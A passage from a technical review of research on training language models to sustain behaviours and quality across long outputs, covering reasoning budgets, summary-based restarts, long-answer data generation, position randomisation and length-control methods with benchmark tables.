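YaRN normally also sharpens attention, which should counteract dilution. An and colleagues turned the sharpening off because it made long reasoning worse, even though it helps with retrieval. For this model, unfamiliar rotations seem to have done more harm than dilution. However, YaRN sharpens attention throughout the network, including in heads that may need to spread it, so the worse reasoning doesn't show that dilution was harmless.

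POLARIS and e3 appear to give conflicting advice because their training problems differed in difficulty. POLARIS recommends starting with the longest output length the model's developers suggest, if there is enough computing power, because shortening answers in the first stage is risky. In e3, a long budget worked poorly at first, but the training problems were easy. POLARIS excluded every problem that the model solved in all eight trial attempts, and a long budget for the remaining, harder problems is compatible with the e3 rule.

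### Apriel-Reasoner and preserved abilities

A model can also do well at twice its training budget without any special method. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model with a strict output limit of 16,000 tokens and tested it with a limit of 32,000. It did better than its base model in all four tests and wrote much shorter answers.

| Test with a 32,000-token limit | Base model | Apriel-Reasoner |
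|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 77.3%, 1,900 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |

Pardinas and colleagues describe this result as preserved ability, "not RL-induced extrapolation". The base model already supported long contexts and had learnt from worked examples of reasoning. They do not present the result as a counterexample to the idea that training budgets limit performance, although it looks like one.

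The averages are also weak evidence about answers that ran past 16,000 tokens, because an improvement in the shorter answers could hide a decline in the longer ones. Scoring the longer answers separately would be a better test.

Another of their experiments supports the argument that pressure to be brief does the most damage on hard problems. Training penalised answers that came close to the length limit. One version applied the same penalty to every problem, while the other multiplied the penalty on a correct answer by the share of attempts at that problem that succeeded. Suppose the penalty starts at 12,000 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at 16,000. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens then loses 0.75 under the fixed version, but only 0.09 under the adjusted version if one attempt in eight solved the problem.

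On AIME 2025, the model trained with the fixed penalty scored 71.7 per cent, slightly below the base model, while the one trained with the adjusted penalty scored 78.3 per cent with 2 per cent more tokens. On the hardest group of problems, the adjusted version wrote longer answers, and accuracy rose from 10 to 22 per cent. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the exact differences are uncertain.

The three projects differ in how much earlier training had prepared the model for the longer test:

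| Model | Limit in reinforcement learning | Limit in testing | Earlier preparation | Result at the longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e3 | 8,000, then 16,000 | 32,000 | Outputs of up to 32,000 | Continued to improve |
| POLARIS, original positions | 40,000 to 52,000 | Up to 96,000 | Pretraining context of 32,000 | Levelled off after 64,000 |
| POLARIS with YaRN | 40,000 to 52,000 | Up to 96,000 | Pretraining context of 32,000 | Rose towards 96,000 |
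| Apriel-Reasoner | 16,000 | 32,000 | Long-context ability in the base model | Better than the base model |

Going past the latest training budget seems to matter less when the model could already work at the longer length. The models also differ in size, data and rewards, so the comparison doesn't prove this. A cleaner experiment would take two copies of a base model, train only one on 32,000-token answers, and then apply the same reinforcement learning to both with a 16,000-token budget.

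### Written proofs and immediate answers

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that writing out the reasoning helps a model with some longer problems and hurts it with others. It should help because the model can take a long problem one familiar step at a time. They built a data set of 23 million statements in formal logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, and tested them on statements that needed longer proofs. Some models learnt to write the proof before giving a verdict, and others to give the verdict at once.

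The comparison is useful because only the models that wrote proofs had to produce answers longer than those in training. An immediate verdict is the same length however long the proof would have been.

Tong and colleagues varied the statements' breadth, meaning the number of different statements of a given size, and their depth, meaning the number of steps needed to settle one. Models that wrote proofs usually did better on broad, shallow sets, but models that gave immediate verdicts were more accurate on narrow, deep ones. The largest gap in favour of immediate verdicts was 50 percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on statements about fitting pigeons into too few holes.

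On the deep sets, the proof-writing models often failed because many of their long proofs never reached a verdict, though they made fewer wrong classifications in general. Training on shorter proofs did not make these models stop at a familiar length, perhaps because the verdict depends on completing the proof.

To look for a mechanism, Tong and colleagues trained a one-layer network on a simpler task. Symbols formed separate chains, and the network had to decide whether one symbol led to another. They trained it on pairs a short distance apart and tested it on pairs farther apart. When it answered immediately, accuracy on the more distant pairs fell to about a quarter each time the number of chains doubled, because it had learnt associations specific to the training pairs. When it first listed the symbols in the chain, accuracy held steady as the number of chains grew.

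Answering immediately worked better on longer chains. Doubling the network's width allowed it to learn chains twice as long when it answered at once, but only about 1.4 times as long when it listed the symbols first. The list grew with the chain, so the model had to pick out a weak signal from more and more tokens to reach its final verdict, much as in attention dilution. Tong and colleagues warn that this doesn't explain why large models fail to finish their proofs. All their models learnt from fixed examples, so a model that develops its own reasoning through reinforcement learning may behave differently.

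### Reasoning Cache

If long stretches of text cause trouble, a model can instead reason in shorter ones. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, do this by alternating between reasoning and summarising:

1. The model reads the problem and the latest summary, which is empty at the start, and reasons for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It reads the problem, this reasoning and the previous summary, and writes a new summary of up to 2,048 tokens.
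3. The software discards the reasoning and keeps the summary.
4. The model starts the next round from the problem and the new summary.

Each round allows at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and nearly all of the original model's answers had finished within that length. Twelve rounds therefore allow about 192,000 tokens in total, and 32 rounds allow about 512,000. The last round's answer counts as the final answer.

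Wu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reason better from summaries. In each training step, the model ran three rounds on a problem. They then picked two of its summaries, had the model make eight attempts from each, and rewarded correct answers. Later in training, they stored old summaries and used them as starting points, so the model could practise later rounds without generating the earlier ones.

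| Accuracy | AIME 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer of up to 16,000 tokens | 46.0% | 39.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, one answer of up to 32,000 | 54.8% | 48.3% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| Original model with summaries | 59.4% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, then summaries | 66.0% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
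| Trained to reason from summaries | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.0% | 34.1% |

The runs with summaries used 192,000 tokens on the first two tests and 256,000 on the others. FrontierScience covers physics, chemistry and biology, although all the training problems were mathematical.

The abstract of *Reasoning Cache* reports a rise on HMMT from 40 to 70 per cent with a 512,000-token budget. The 40 per cent matches the original model's score with a single 16,000-token answer, so the rise combines the effects of training, summaries and many more tokens. The table's results at 192,000 tokens roughly separate these effects. Summaries alone added 17 points to the original model's score, and training the model to use them added nearly 10 more.

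Keeping the context short seems to be part of the reason. The original model scored 56.7 per cent on HMMT when it received a summary of its previous answer, and 46.7 or 50.0 per cent, depending on the instructions, when it received the full answer. But a summary also removes distracting detail, so length may not explain the whole difference. The most common strategy in later rounds was to check the earlier result, so the method also gains from repeated attempts. Cutting each round to 8,000 tokens made little difference, but at 4,000 nearly half the rounds ended before the model had reached an answer, and accuracy fell substantially.

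One long answer can still work well in a model prepared for it. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a specialised reasoning model of the same size, scored 81.3 per cent on AIME 2025 with a limit of 81,000 tokens and no summaries, above the best score in the table. A model using Reasoning Cache returns only the text of its last round, so the method lets it think for longer but not write a longer document.

### Declines within the training range

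A stretch of reasoning can be too long for a model even if it fits within the training budget. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, showed this with a test similar to one for fading. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and gave it prompts that each contained 64 multiplication problems. The problems did not depend on each other, and each multiplied a three-digit number by a two-digit one, so later problems were no harder than earlier ones.

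When the model kept all its earlier text, accuracy fell below 5 per cent by the last problems. In the other versions, the software cut the text every 2,048 tokens and restarted the model with the original prompt and at most 256 tokens of notes or copied text. With these restarts, accuracy stayed above 60 per cent.

| What the model kept after each cut | Correct answers over all 64 problems |
|---|---|
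| All earlier text (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| An ordinary summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A summary from a specially trained model and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact statement of progress and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Cao and Xie counted unanswered problems as wrong, so early endings could have caused part of the decline. In a related test with 16,000 tokens and no cuts, the model often stopped too soon, but it also got much worse at multiplication. It reached the last seven problems in 53 per cent of runs, and only 7 per cent of the answers it gave there were correct.

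This decline began after far less text than e3 or POLARIS allowed. The last problems came after about 11,000 tokens, and Cao and Xie did not vary the length of the training answers, so they can't say whether longer ones would have helped. Each cut also brought the prompt closer, removed competing tokens and deleted the model's earlier mistakes, so distance, dilution and self-conditioning could each explain the improvement.

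The same test exposed a weakness in Reasoning Cache. Cao and Xie ran its method on the small model with eight rounds of 16,000 tokens and a perfect record of every earlier answer. Accuracy on the last problems was 4 per cent after the first round and 28 per cent after the eighth. Their own method reached 80 per cent with fewer than half as many tokens. Rounds of 16,000 tokens were too long for this model, so each new round failed in much the same place. Developers need to know up to what length a model stays reliable, which may be well below its training budget.

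The advantage was smaller on harder problems. Cao and Xie's method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 220 competition problems from 40.4 to 46.5 per cent with 32,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens, Reasoning Cache scored 4.2 points higher than their method on the same problems. The cuts nearly eliminated loops of repeated text, which had stopped many uncut solutions from making progress.

The multiplication experiment could test fading directly with a small change. Its prompt specified the form "Answer k = v" for each result. Researchers could fine-tune a model to use an unusual form on sets of five problems, then test it on sets of 64 without mentioning the form in the prompt. A program could check the form and the arithmetic separately. If the form disappeared while the arithmetic remained accurate, a general decline in the text could not explain the loss.

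### Budgets for agents

An agent works in rounds, calling tools and reading the results. Its position count restarts at 1 with each reply, but the session's context keeps growing. Every reply can therefore stay within the output limit while the session grows far longer than those in training. McMillan's coding agent stopped writing comments over the course of such a session, not within a single long reply.

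The e3 experiments suggest how a limit on a whole session might affect an agent. If training rewards only the tasks it completes within 20 steps, and many tasks need 40, it may learn to hand in unfinished work. If the limit is generous and the tasks are easy, it may learn to keep checking finished work, since Setlur and colleagues found that long budgets on easy problems encouraged excessive searching. But their experiments covered mathematics and number puzzles, where an attempt is a single answer.

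Wu and colleagues tested their models in the DeepSeekMath agent, a program that has a model write several solutions, then repeatedly check and revise them. On HMMT, the original model scored 57.5 per cent and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 61.3. The model trained to reason from summaries scored 65.8 per cent without writing summaries and 74.6 per cent when it used them to produce its solutions. Training on short rounds evidently taught it to make better use of other text it had written, such as its criticism of its own solutions.

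Restarting from a summary could help an agent maintain a trained behaviour that starts anew in each reply, such as a format or tone, but it is riskier for anything that depends on the whole session. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Cao and Xie found that a method which kept mostly the latest text often lost the coordinate system and goal positions that the model had worked out near the beginning. Even their trained summaries retained only 24 to 59 per cent of the items that a program extracted from the original reasoning, depending on the task. An agent that relied on such a summary could still write its closing report but leave out much of the work it had done.

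## Training data and methods that widen the range of lengths

Restarting a model from a summary keeps each stretch of text short, but it can't produce one long document in which a trained behaviour lasts to the end. That requires widening the range of lengths over which the model itself is reliable, most directly by fine-tuning it on longer answers. Other methods change the token positions used in training or help the model keep track of length. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by whether answers reach a requested length or whether the model can use a long input, so the evidence that they reduce fading is indirect.

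### Writing long training answers in parts

A model that stops at 2,000 words can't write a 10,000-word training example in one go. Bai and colleagues got around this with a pipeline called AgentWrite:

1. The model reads the request and writes a plan. Each line gives the main point of one paragraph and a word count between 200 and 1,000.
2. The model writes the paragraphs one at a time. Each call includes the request, the plan and everything written so far.

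With GPT-4o, the pipeline raised the longest output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. The researchers tested it on LongBench-Write, a set of 120 writing requests that each state a length. An answer of exactly the requested length scores 100, and the score falls to zero at a third or four times that length. On requests for 4,000 words or more, GPT-4o scored 5.6 on its own and 86.8 with the pipeline. The quality score also rose slightly, from 85.3 to 87.5, although GPT-4o was grading its own output.

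Writing the paragraphs in parallel, without showing the model its earlier text, lowered the quality score on these requests to 80.9. Even the sequential version sometimes restated earlier paragraphs or summarised too often, and a model trained on such text could pick up those habits.

To build the training set, Bai and colleagues chose 6,000 requests that needed answers of more than 2,000 words. Half came from the fine-tuning data for GLM-4, a Chinese chat model, and half from a public log of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o answered them through the pipeline. The researchers then mixed the results with 180,000 ordinary chat examples and fine-tuned GLM-4-9B on the mixture, about 3 per cent of which was long answers.

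| Requested length | Length score without the long answers | With the long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| 500 to 2,000 words | 77.8 | 75.6 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 words | 25.7 | 76.0 |
| 4,000 to 20,000 words | 0 | 80.3 |

The long training answers barely affected performance on short requests. They raised the maximum length the fine-tuned models could write, but the models still could not write beyond 20,000 words. Fewer than 100 training answers were that long or longer.

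Training the model to write a plan before each answer made little difference. The overall length score rose from 78.6 to 80.9, and quality fell from 82.3 to 81.8. Direct preference optimisation helped more. The preference pairs came from four sampled answers to each of about 4,000 long writing requests, with the best as the preferred answer and a random one of the others as the rejected answer. After training on these pairs and about 50,000 general ones, the model scored 82.6 for length and 85.4 for quality.

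Writing an answer in parts could also help with fading, though Bai and colleagues did not test this. If a model reliably keeps to a format for 1,000 words, it can keep to it in each paragraph, and the joined text will still follow the format at word 9,000. A model that writes the whole answer at once may drop the format halfway, and the developer would then train the next model on that mistake. The prompts for later paragraphs still grow long, so a developer should check those paragraphs separately.

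### How few long examples are enough

Many examples in the LongWriter data were poorly suited to teaching a model to match a requested length. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, found that 71 per cent of the requests didn't state a length. Other examples had answers far from the stated length, such as one of about 16,000 words for a request for a 50,000-word romance.

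The researchers removed requests that did not specify a length, then removed answers with a length score below 80, which kept only answers between 71 and 160 per cent of the requested length. This left 666 of the 6,000 examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had already had general chat training, on several data mixtures.

| Training data | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.9 | 85.9 |
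| All 6,000 long examples and 6,000 general ones | 52.8 | 80.0 |
| All 6,000 long examples and 180,000 general ones | 64.6 | 79.4 |
| 666 filtered examples only | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| 666 filtered examples and 13,320 general ones | 75.6 | 83.4 |

The filtered examples worked better than the full set, even when used alone. But the filter used the same formula as the test, which favours the filtered examples, and the runs differed in the number of passes through the data. Quality fell in every run, though least in the last one.

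GLM-4-9B-Chat, trained with the same recipe, scored 77.4 for length, close to LongWriter-9B's 78.6, with less than 4 per cent as many training examples. It needed fewer examples in large part because it was already a chat model, whereas LongWriter started from a base model and needed the 180,000 chat examples to become one.

*Long Is More for Alignment* fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in Alpaca, a set of 52,000. GPT-4 preferred this model in 46.3 per cent of comparisons with a model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had selected or written by hand. It preferred the LIMA model in 28.3 per cent. GPT-3.5-Turbo had given most of the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples a score of only 3.5 out of 5, so choosing by that score would have missed them.

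LIMA's training responses were more than twice as long as Alpaca's, yet the two models wrote answers of similar length. Longer training responses therefore don't always produce longer output, at least when the request doesn't specify a length. The experiment compared general helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether any behaviour lasted beyond the training length.

### Self-Lengthen

LongWriter's data came from a stronger model, GPT-4o. Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, showed that a model can produce long training answers by extending its own. They start with two copies of the same chat model, a Generator that answers requests and an Extender that lengthens the answers. Suppose the Generator writes 1,000 words:

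1. The Extender expands the first 500 words to about 1,000.
2. The software cuts the last third of the expansion, leaving about 667 words, so that it doesn't end on a conclusion.
3. The Extender sees the whole original answer and continues from the 667 words, which show it how much detail to add. The result has about 2,000 words.
4. After up to three such extensions, the researchers train the Generator to write the longer answer directly and the Extender to turn short answers into long ones.
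5. Both updated models start the next round.

Between rounds, filters remove answers that grew by less than 20 per cent, repeat themselves, mix languages or don't end with normal punctuation. Random sampling then favours longer answers, always dropping the shortest fifth and dropping a quarter of those at the median length. After three rounds, average length had risen from about 1,000 words to about 8,000, and quality had fallen slightly. Finally, the researchers add each answer's actual length to its request and fine-tune the original model on the pairs.

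They compared three sources of long training data on 240 requests for 2,000 to 8,000 words.

| Source of long answers | Qwen2-7B: length | Qwen2-7B: quality | Llama-3.1-8B: length | Llama-3.1-8B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 81.7 | 2.4 | 79.4 |
| Human texts with requests written for them | 58.3 | 85.7 | 18.5 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o, planning and writing in parts | 58.5 | 85.5 | 49.4 | 82.9 |
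| Self-Lengthen | 60.5 | 85.8 | 51.6 | 83.4 |

Human texts worked well for Qwen here, although a similar method had failed for Bai and colleagues. Quan and colleagues added a length to every request, and they report that the original data sets did far worse without this step. This result and Chen and colleagues' filtering suggest that the match between request and answer matters as much as the answer's length. On Llama, the human texts led to frequent repetition, and the researchers could not establish why.

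Self-Lengthen lowered MMLU scores by 0.4 points for Qwen and 2.7 for Llama. It also requires several rounds of generation and training for two models, which is a lot of work if a few hundred good examples would be enough.

The instructions to the Extender affect style as well as length. When Quan and colleagues told it to add examples and sub-paragraphs instead of elaborating on details, the final answers had 10 per cent more paragraphs on average. A developer could also tell it to preserve a trained format, which might otherwise become sparser as the answer gets longer. For example, if the Extender expanded a 1,000-word answer with ten citations to 8,000 words without adding any citations, training on the result would teach the model to cite an eighth as often.

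### The mix and the averaging rule

Long examples are usually a small part of the training data, so their influence depends on how the software averages the loss. Suppose a data set has 950 answers of 200 tokens and 50 answers of 4,000, and every token has about the same loss. The short answers contain 190,000 tokens and the long ones 200,000. If the software averages over tokens, the long answers carry

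$$\frac{50 \times 4{,}000}{950 \times 200 + 50 \times 4{,}000} = 51\%$$

of the loss. If it first averages within each answer and then across answers, they carry only 50 parts in 1,000, or 5 per cent. A token in a long answer then has a twentieth of the weight of a token in a short one.

The 50 long answers supply all the training signal beyond position 200. Tokens after that position account for 49 per cent of the loss under token averaging and 4.75 per cent under example averaging.

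Training software often averages the loss within each batch of examples, which changes these figures. If it draws batches of eight at random, about two thirds of them contain no long answer. Long answers then account for only about 26 per cent of the loss across training, even with token averaging inside each batch. Bai and colleagues packed examples into sequences of 32,000 tokens, which puts more text into each batch and should reduce this effect.

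One group found that averaging the loss by example gave worse results on long outputs, and switched to averaging by token. Chen and colleagues did the same, though neither group published scores comparing the two rules. Giving long answers more weight may harm short ones. In *LARFT*, supervised fine-tuning on answers of 10 to 4,000 words made models much worse at hitting short targets. The average length error for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 24.0 to 47.8. The researchers suspect that long answers dominated the loss, but they did not test other averaging rules.

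The long answers' share of the loss depends on both the mix and the averaging rule, so a developer should calculate it before training. The long answers must also show the behaviour late in the text. With a marker every 100 tokens, the 50 long answers contain 1,900 markers after position 200, as many as all the short answers together. If the marker appeared only in the first 200 tokens of each long answer, the model would learn from the other 190,000 tokens to leave it out.

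The long answers also need to cover the same kinds of task as the short ones. If all 50 were stories, the model might learn to keep up the marker in long stories but not in long reports.

### Long data and short tasks

Training on long examples doesn't necessarily make a model worse at short tasks. Zheng and colleagues trained each of their fine-tuned models on a billion tokens and tested them on nine short benchmarks. The three models trained on long examples averaged 57.8 to 58.3, while the two trained on short examples averaged 53.4 and 57.5. The gap between the two short-example models was larger than the gap between the better of them and the long-example models, so content probably mattered more than length. However, the model trained on one of the long data sets scored only 68.3 per cent on everyday physical reasoning, while every other model scored at least 75.

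The researchers traced part of the benefit to attention. When they moved the attention weights from a model trained on long data into one trained on short data, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 54.7 to 67.8 per cent, almost matching the long-data model's 68.8.

Training on an equal mix of long and short examples gave the best results on school mathematics, while training on long examples alone gave the best results on MMLU. The mix also reduced the model's tendency to accept false statements in the prompt. However, the long examples consisted mostly of long inputs, so these results don't show how many long answers a model can be trained on before its short answers get worse.

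### Randomising token positions

Long training texts are expensive, and a developer may have few of them. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026) instead gives short texts the positions of longer ones. For a text of $L$ tokens, the software draws $L$ different positions from a larger range, sorts them and assigns them to the tokens in order. A six-token text might get positions 2, 5, 11, 12, 19 and 24. The last token is then 22 positions from the first, with only four tokens between them.

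The upper limit of the range rises during training, from 8,000 to 16,000 in one experiment, so that the gaps between positions grow gradually. Training also uses YaRN, which slows some of the rotations in rotary encoding. In normal use, the positions are consecutive again, and the model still uses YaRN.

Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned adapters on BABILong, a test that hides a few facts in the text of unrelated books and asks where an object was at some point. The training texts had up to 8,000 tokens. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were as follows:

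| Accuracy by input length | Up to 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 95.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 90.2% | 63.0% |
| LoRA with YaRN | 90.5% | 89.5% | 86.2% | 82.3% | 67.2% |
| Randomized YaRN | 91.4% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 90.2% | 83.9% |

Randomising the positions helped mainly at 128,000 tokens, where it raised accuracy by 9.5 points on Olmo 3 and 5.9 points on Qwen3-14B compared with YaRN alone. But ordinary LoRA was still better within the training range.

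In a second test, MRCR, models had to find one reply in a long conversation and copy it out. After training with randomised positions on 60 examples of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.8 on inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 after ordinary LoRA. But on inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens it scored 69.2, compared with 96.6 after ordinary LoRA. Randomising positions can therefore lower scores substantially at lengths just beyond the training range. Each length group had only about 30 questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

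In a test on MRCR, removing the gradual increase in range lowered the average score beyond the training length from 72.7 to 66.5. The score fell from 68.8 to 58.8 on the longest inputs, and by about 8 points on average on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The version without the gradual increase did slightly better only between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, at 74.9 against 72.8.

For Qwen, the sampled positions never went above 16,000, yet the benefit extended to 128,000, so the method can't have worked only by training the adapter on every distance it would later handle. Perhaps irregular gaps stop the adapter from relying on exact distances.

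All these tests used long inputs, and the BABILong answers were only a few words long. For long outputs, a developer could use the method to spread a 300-token training answer over thousands of positions, which would train the new weights at large distances from the prompt. But the model would still attend to at most 300 answer tokens and learn to stop after 300. The answer would also contain none of the model's own earlier mistakes. The method might therefore help if unfamiliar distances cause fading, but it would not obviously correct attention dilution or self-conditioning.

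### Counting down the remaining length

Some fine-tuning methods give the model explicit information about length. *Hansel* inserts hidden tokens into the training answers that count down the remaining words. For a 25-word answer with a token every ten words, the first token encodes the target length as two ten-word steps plus five words. Later tokens mark two steps left after five words, one step left after 15, and zero at the end. The model learns to write these tokens itself, and the software removes them before the user sees the answer.

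A model trained only on perfect countdowns might stop mid-sentence at zero. The researchers placed the zero token slightly before the end in a fifth of the training examples, so the model could learn to finish its sentence. They also removed the ten tokens before zero from the loss, to avoid teaching it to leave sentences unfinished.

They compared this method with fine-tuning that only states the target in the prompt. Both used Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on summaries and dialogue replies. At a target of 130 words, well beyond the typical length in most of the data sets, the average errors were:

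| Data set | Target stated in the prompt | Countdown tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue | 18.5 words | 2.1 words |
| Booking dialogue | 23.9 words | 7.5 words |
| One-line news summaries | 10.4 words | 1.0 word |
| Longer news summaries | 7.4 words | 1.0 word |

The countdown probably carries over to longer answers because the last tokens always mark two steps, one step and zero, whatever the answer's length. The start can still be unfamiliar. With a token every 20 words, a 130-word answer starts at six steps, a value that short dialogue replies would seldom contain.

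The countdown also prevented endless answers. In the tests at unusual lengths, models with the target only in the prompt failed to stop 15.3 times per 10,000 answers, while models using Hansel always stopped. The researchers left endless answers out of the error averages, so the table makes the prompt-only version look slightly better than it was. But 130 words is far shorter than the answers in which developers worry about fading.

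A similar recurring token could prompt another behaviour. For example, a developer might train the model to write a hidden token meaning "end with a source" before each paragraph. The token would always be close by, which should reduce the effects of distance and attention dilution. However, the model would have to keep producing the token, so the developer would need to maintain a hidden format instead of a visible one.

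### Teaching a model to count its own words

*LARFT* uses reinforcement learning instead of countdown tokens. The model makes four attempts at each request, and each attempt earns

$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\text{actual length} - \text{target}|}{\text{target}}\right)$$

An answer of 800 words to a request for 1,000 receives a reward of 0.8, and one of 2,000 words or more receives zero. The software then shows the model its own answer and trains it to give the correct word count, so even an answer of the wrong length provides a correct example of counting. The weight on counting declines to zero during training, so the length reward gradually takes over.

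The researchers trained four small models on 8,732 requests for 10 to 4,000 words and tested them on the LIFEBench tasks within that range.

| LIFEBench length score | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 29.0 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 42.6 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

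A model trained only on counting kept to requested lengths about as well as before. When training on counting was followed by training with the length reward, scores were 3.9 points higher on average than with the reward alone. Combining the two in the same training run added another 3.0 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the counting weight constant instead of letting it decline cut the score from 80.6 to 73.4.

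In the paper's results, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.5 to 74.5 per cent on school mathematics. It also lost 4.5 points on IFEval, compared with 12.5 with the length reward alone. The paper nevertheless describes the loss of general ability as negligible and gives 2.02 points as the largest drop on three of its tests.

Training and testing covered the same lengths, so this experiment doesn't show whether the skill extends beyond 4,000 words. A developer could adapt the idea by asking the model how many paragraphs in its answer followed a given format, since a program can supply the correct number. That might help the model notice its lapses, but counting alone barely improved length control, so the model would probably also need a reward for following the format.

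### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedies address different parts of the problem, and most of the tests stop well short of a trained behaviour in a long answer.

| Problem | Remedy | Range tested | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers end too soon | Longer training answers | Requests for up to 20,000 words | Repetition and lower quality in some runs |
| Little training late in answers | A larger share of the loss for long answers | Length and general quality only | Possible harm to short answers |
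| Unfamiliar distances | Random positions | Inputs of up to 128,000 tokens | Lower scores at shorter lengths |
| Losing track of length | Countdown tokens | Targets of up to 130 words | Extra tokens in every answer |
| Losing track of length | Length reward and counting | Targets of up to 4,000 words | Cost of reinforcement learning, weaker mathematics in one model |

Other methods address the remaining causes. Recovery examples train the model to return to the behaviour after a lapse, and the penalty on long-short misalignment is meant to reduce drift in the next-token distribution. For reasoning, developers can raise budget and difficulty together or use Reasoning Cache to have the model restart from summaries. InstructReplay protects older skills when the new training answers are short.

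Longer training answers can also encourage padding. A model might learn that good answers are long, then write 2,000 words when 200 would be enough. Bai and colleagues saw no such bias, probably because most of their data was still ordinary chat. Self-Lengthen carries more risk because its sampling favours long answers, and its tests of length control included no request for fewer than 2,000 words.

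Training on long answers can take more computation than their number suggests. In the data-mix example, the 50 long answers contain about half the tokens but account for about 95 per cent of the attention comparisons. This is because attention compares every token with all earlier ones, which makes about 8 million pairs in a 4,000-token answer and 20,000 in a 200-token one. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

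### A procedure for training a behaviour to last

The following steps suit a developer who can write a program to recognise the behaviour. Few of them have direct evidence for fading itself.

1. Measure the problem first. Score the behaviour by position in long answers from the current model, and check separately whether the answers end early. This step follows from the definition of fading.

2. Collect requests that need long answers, on the same topics as the short examples. State the length whenever the model should match one. Stating it is a tested step for length control. Matching the topics is an inference.

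3. Write the long answers in parts, and include the instruction for the behaviour in the prompt for every part. Then remove that instruction from the training example. Writing in parts has worked for length. Using it to preserve a format is an inference.

4. Check every long answer by program. Reject those that repeat themselves or lose the behaviour in later passages. Chen and colleagues' results support strict filtering for length, and the check on the behaviour extends the same idea.

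5. Add some answers that contain a lapse followed by a return to the behaviour, and leave the lapse out of the loss. This worked for refusals early in an answer but is untested thousands of tokens in.

6. Mix the long answers with short ones, average the loss by token and calculate how much of the loss comes from beyond the old length band. Twenty general examples for each long one worked well for Chen and colleagues. The best ratio for other behaviours is unknown.

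7. If long answers are too expensive, try random positions on the short ones and compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence for this comes from long inputs, so its use for long outputs is experimental.

8. Save several copies of the model during training and test each on answers at least twice as long as the longest training answer. Include short requests to detect padding. Comparing copies is an inference from the pretraining experiments on overfitting to length.
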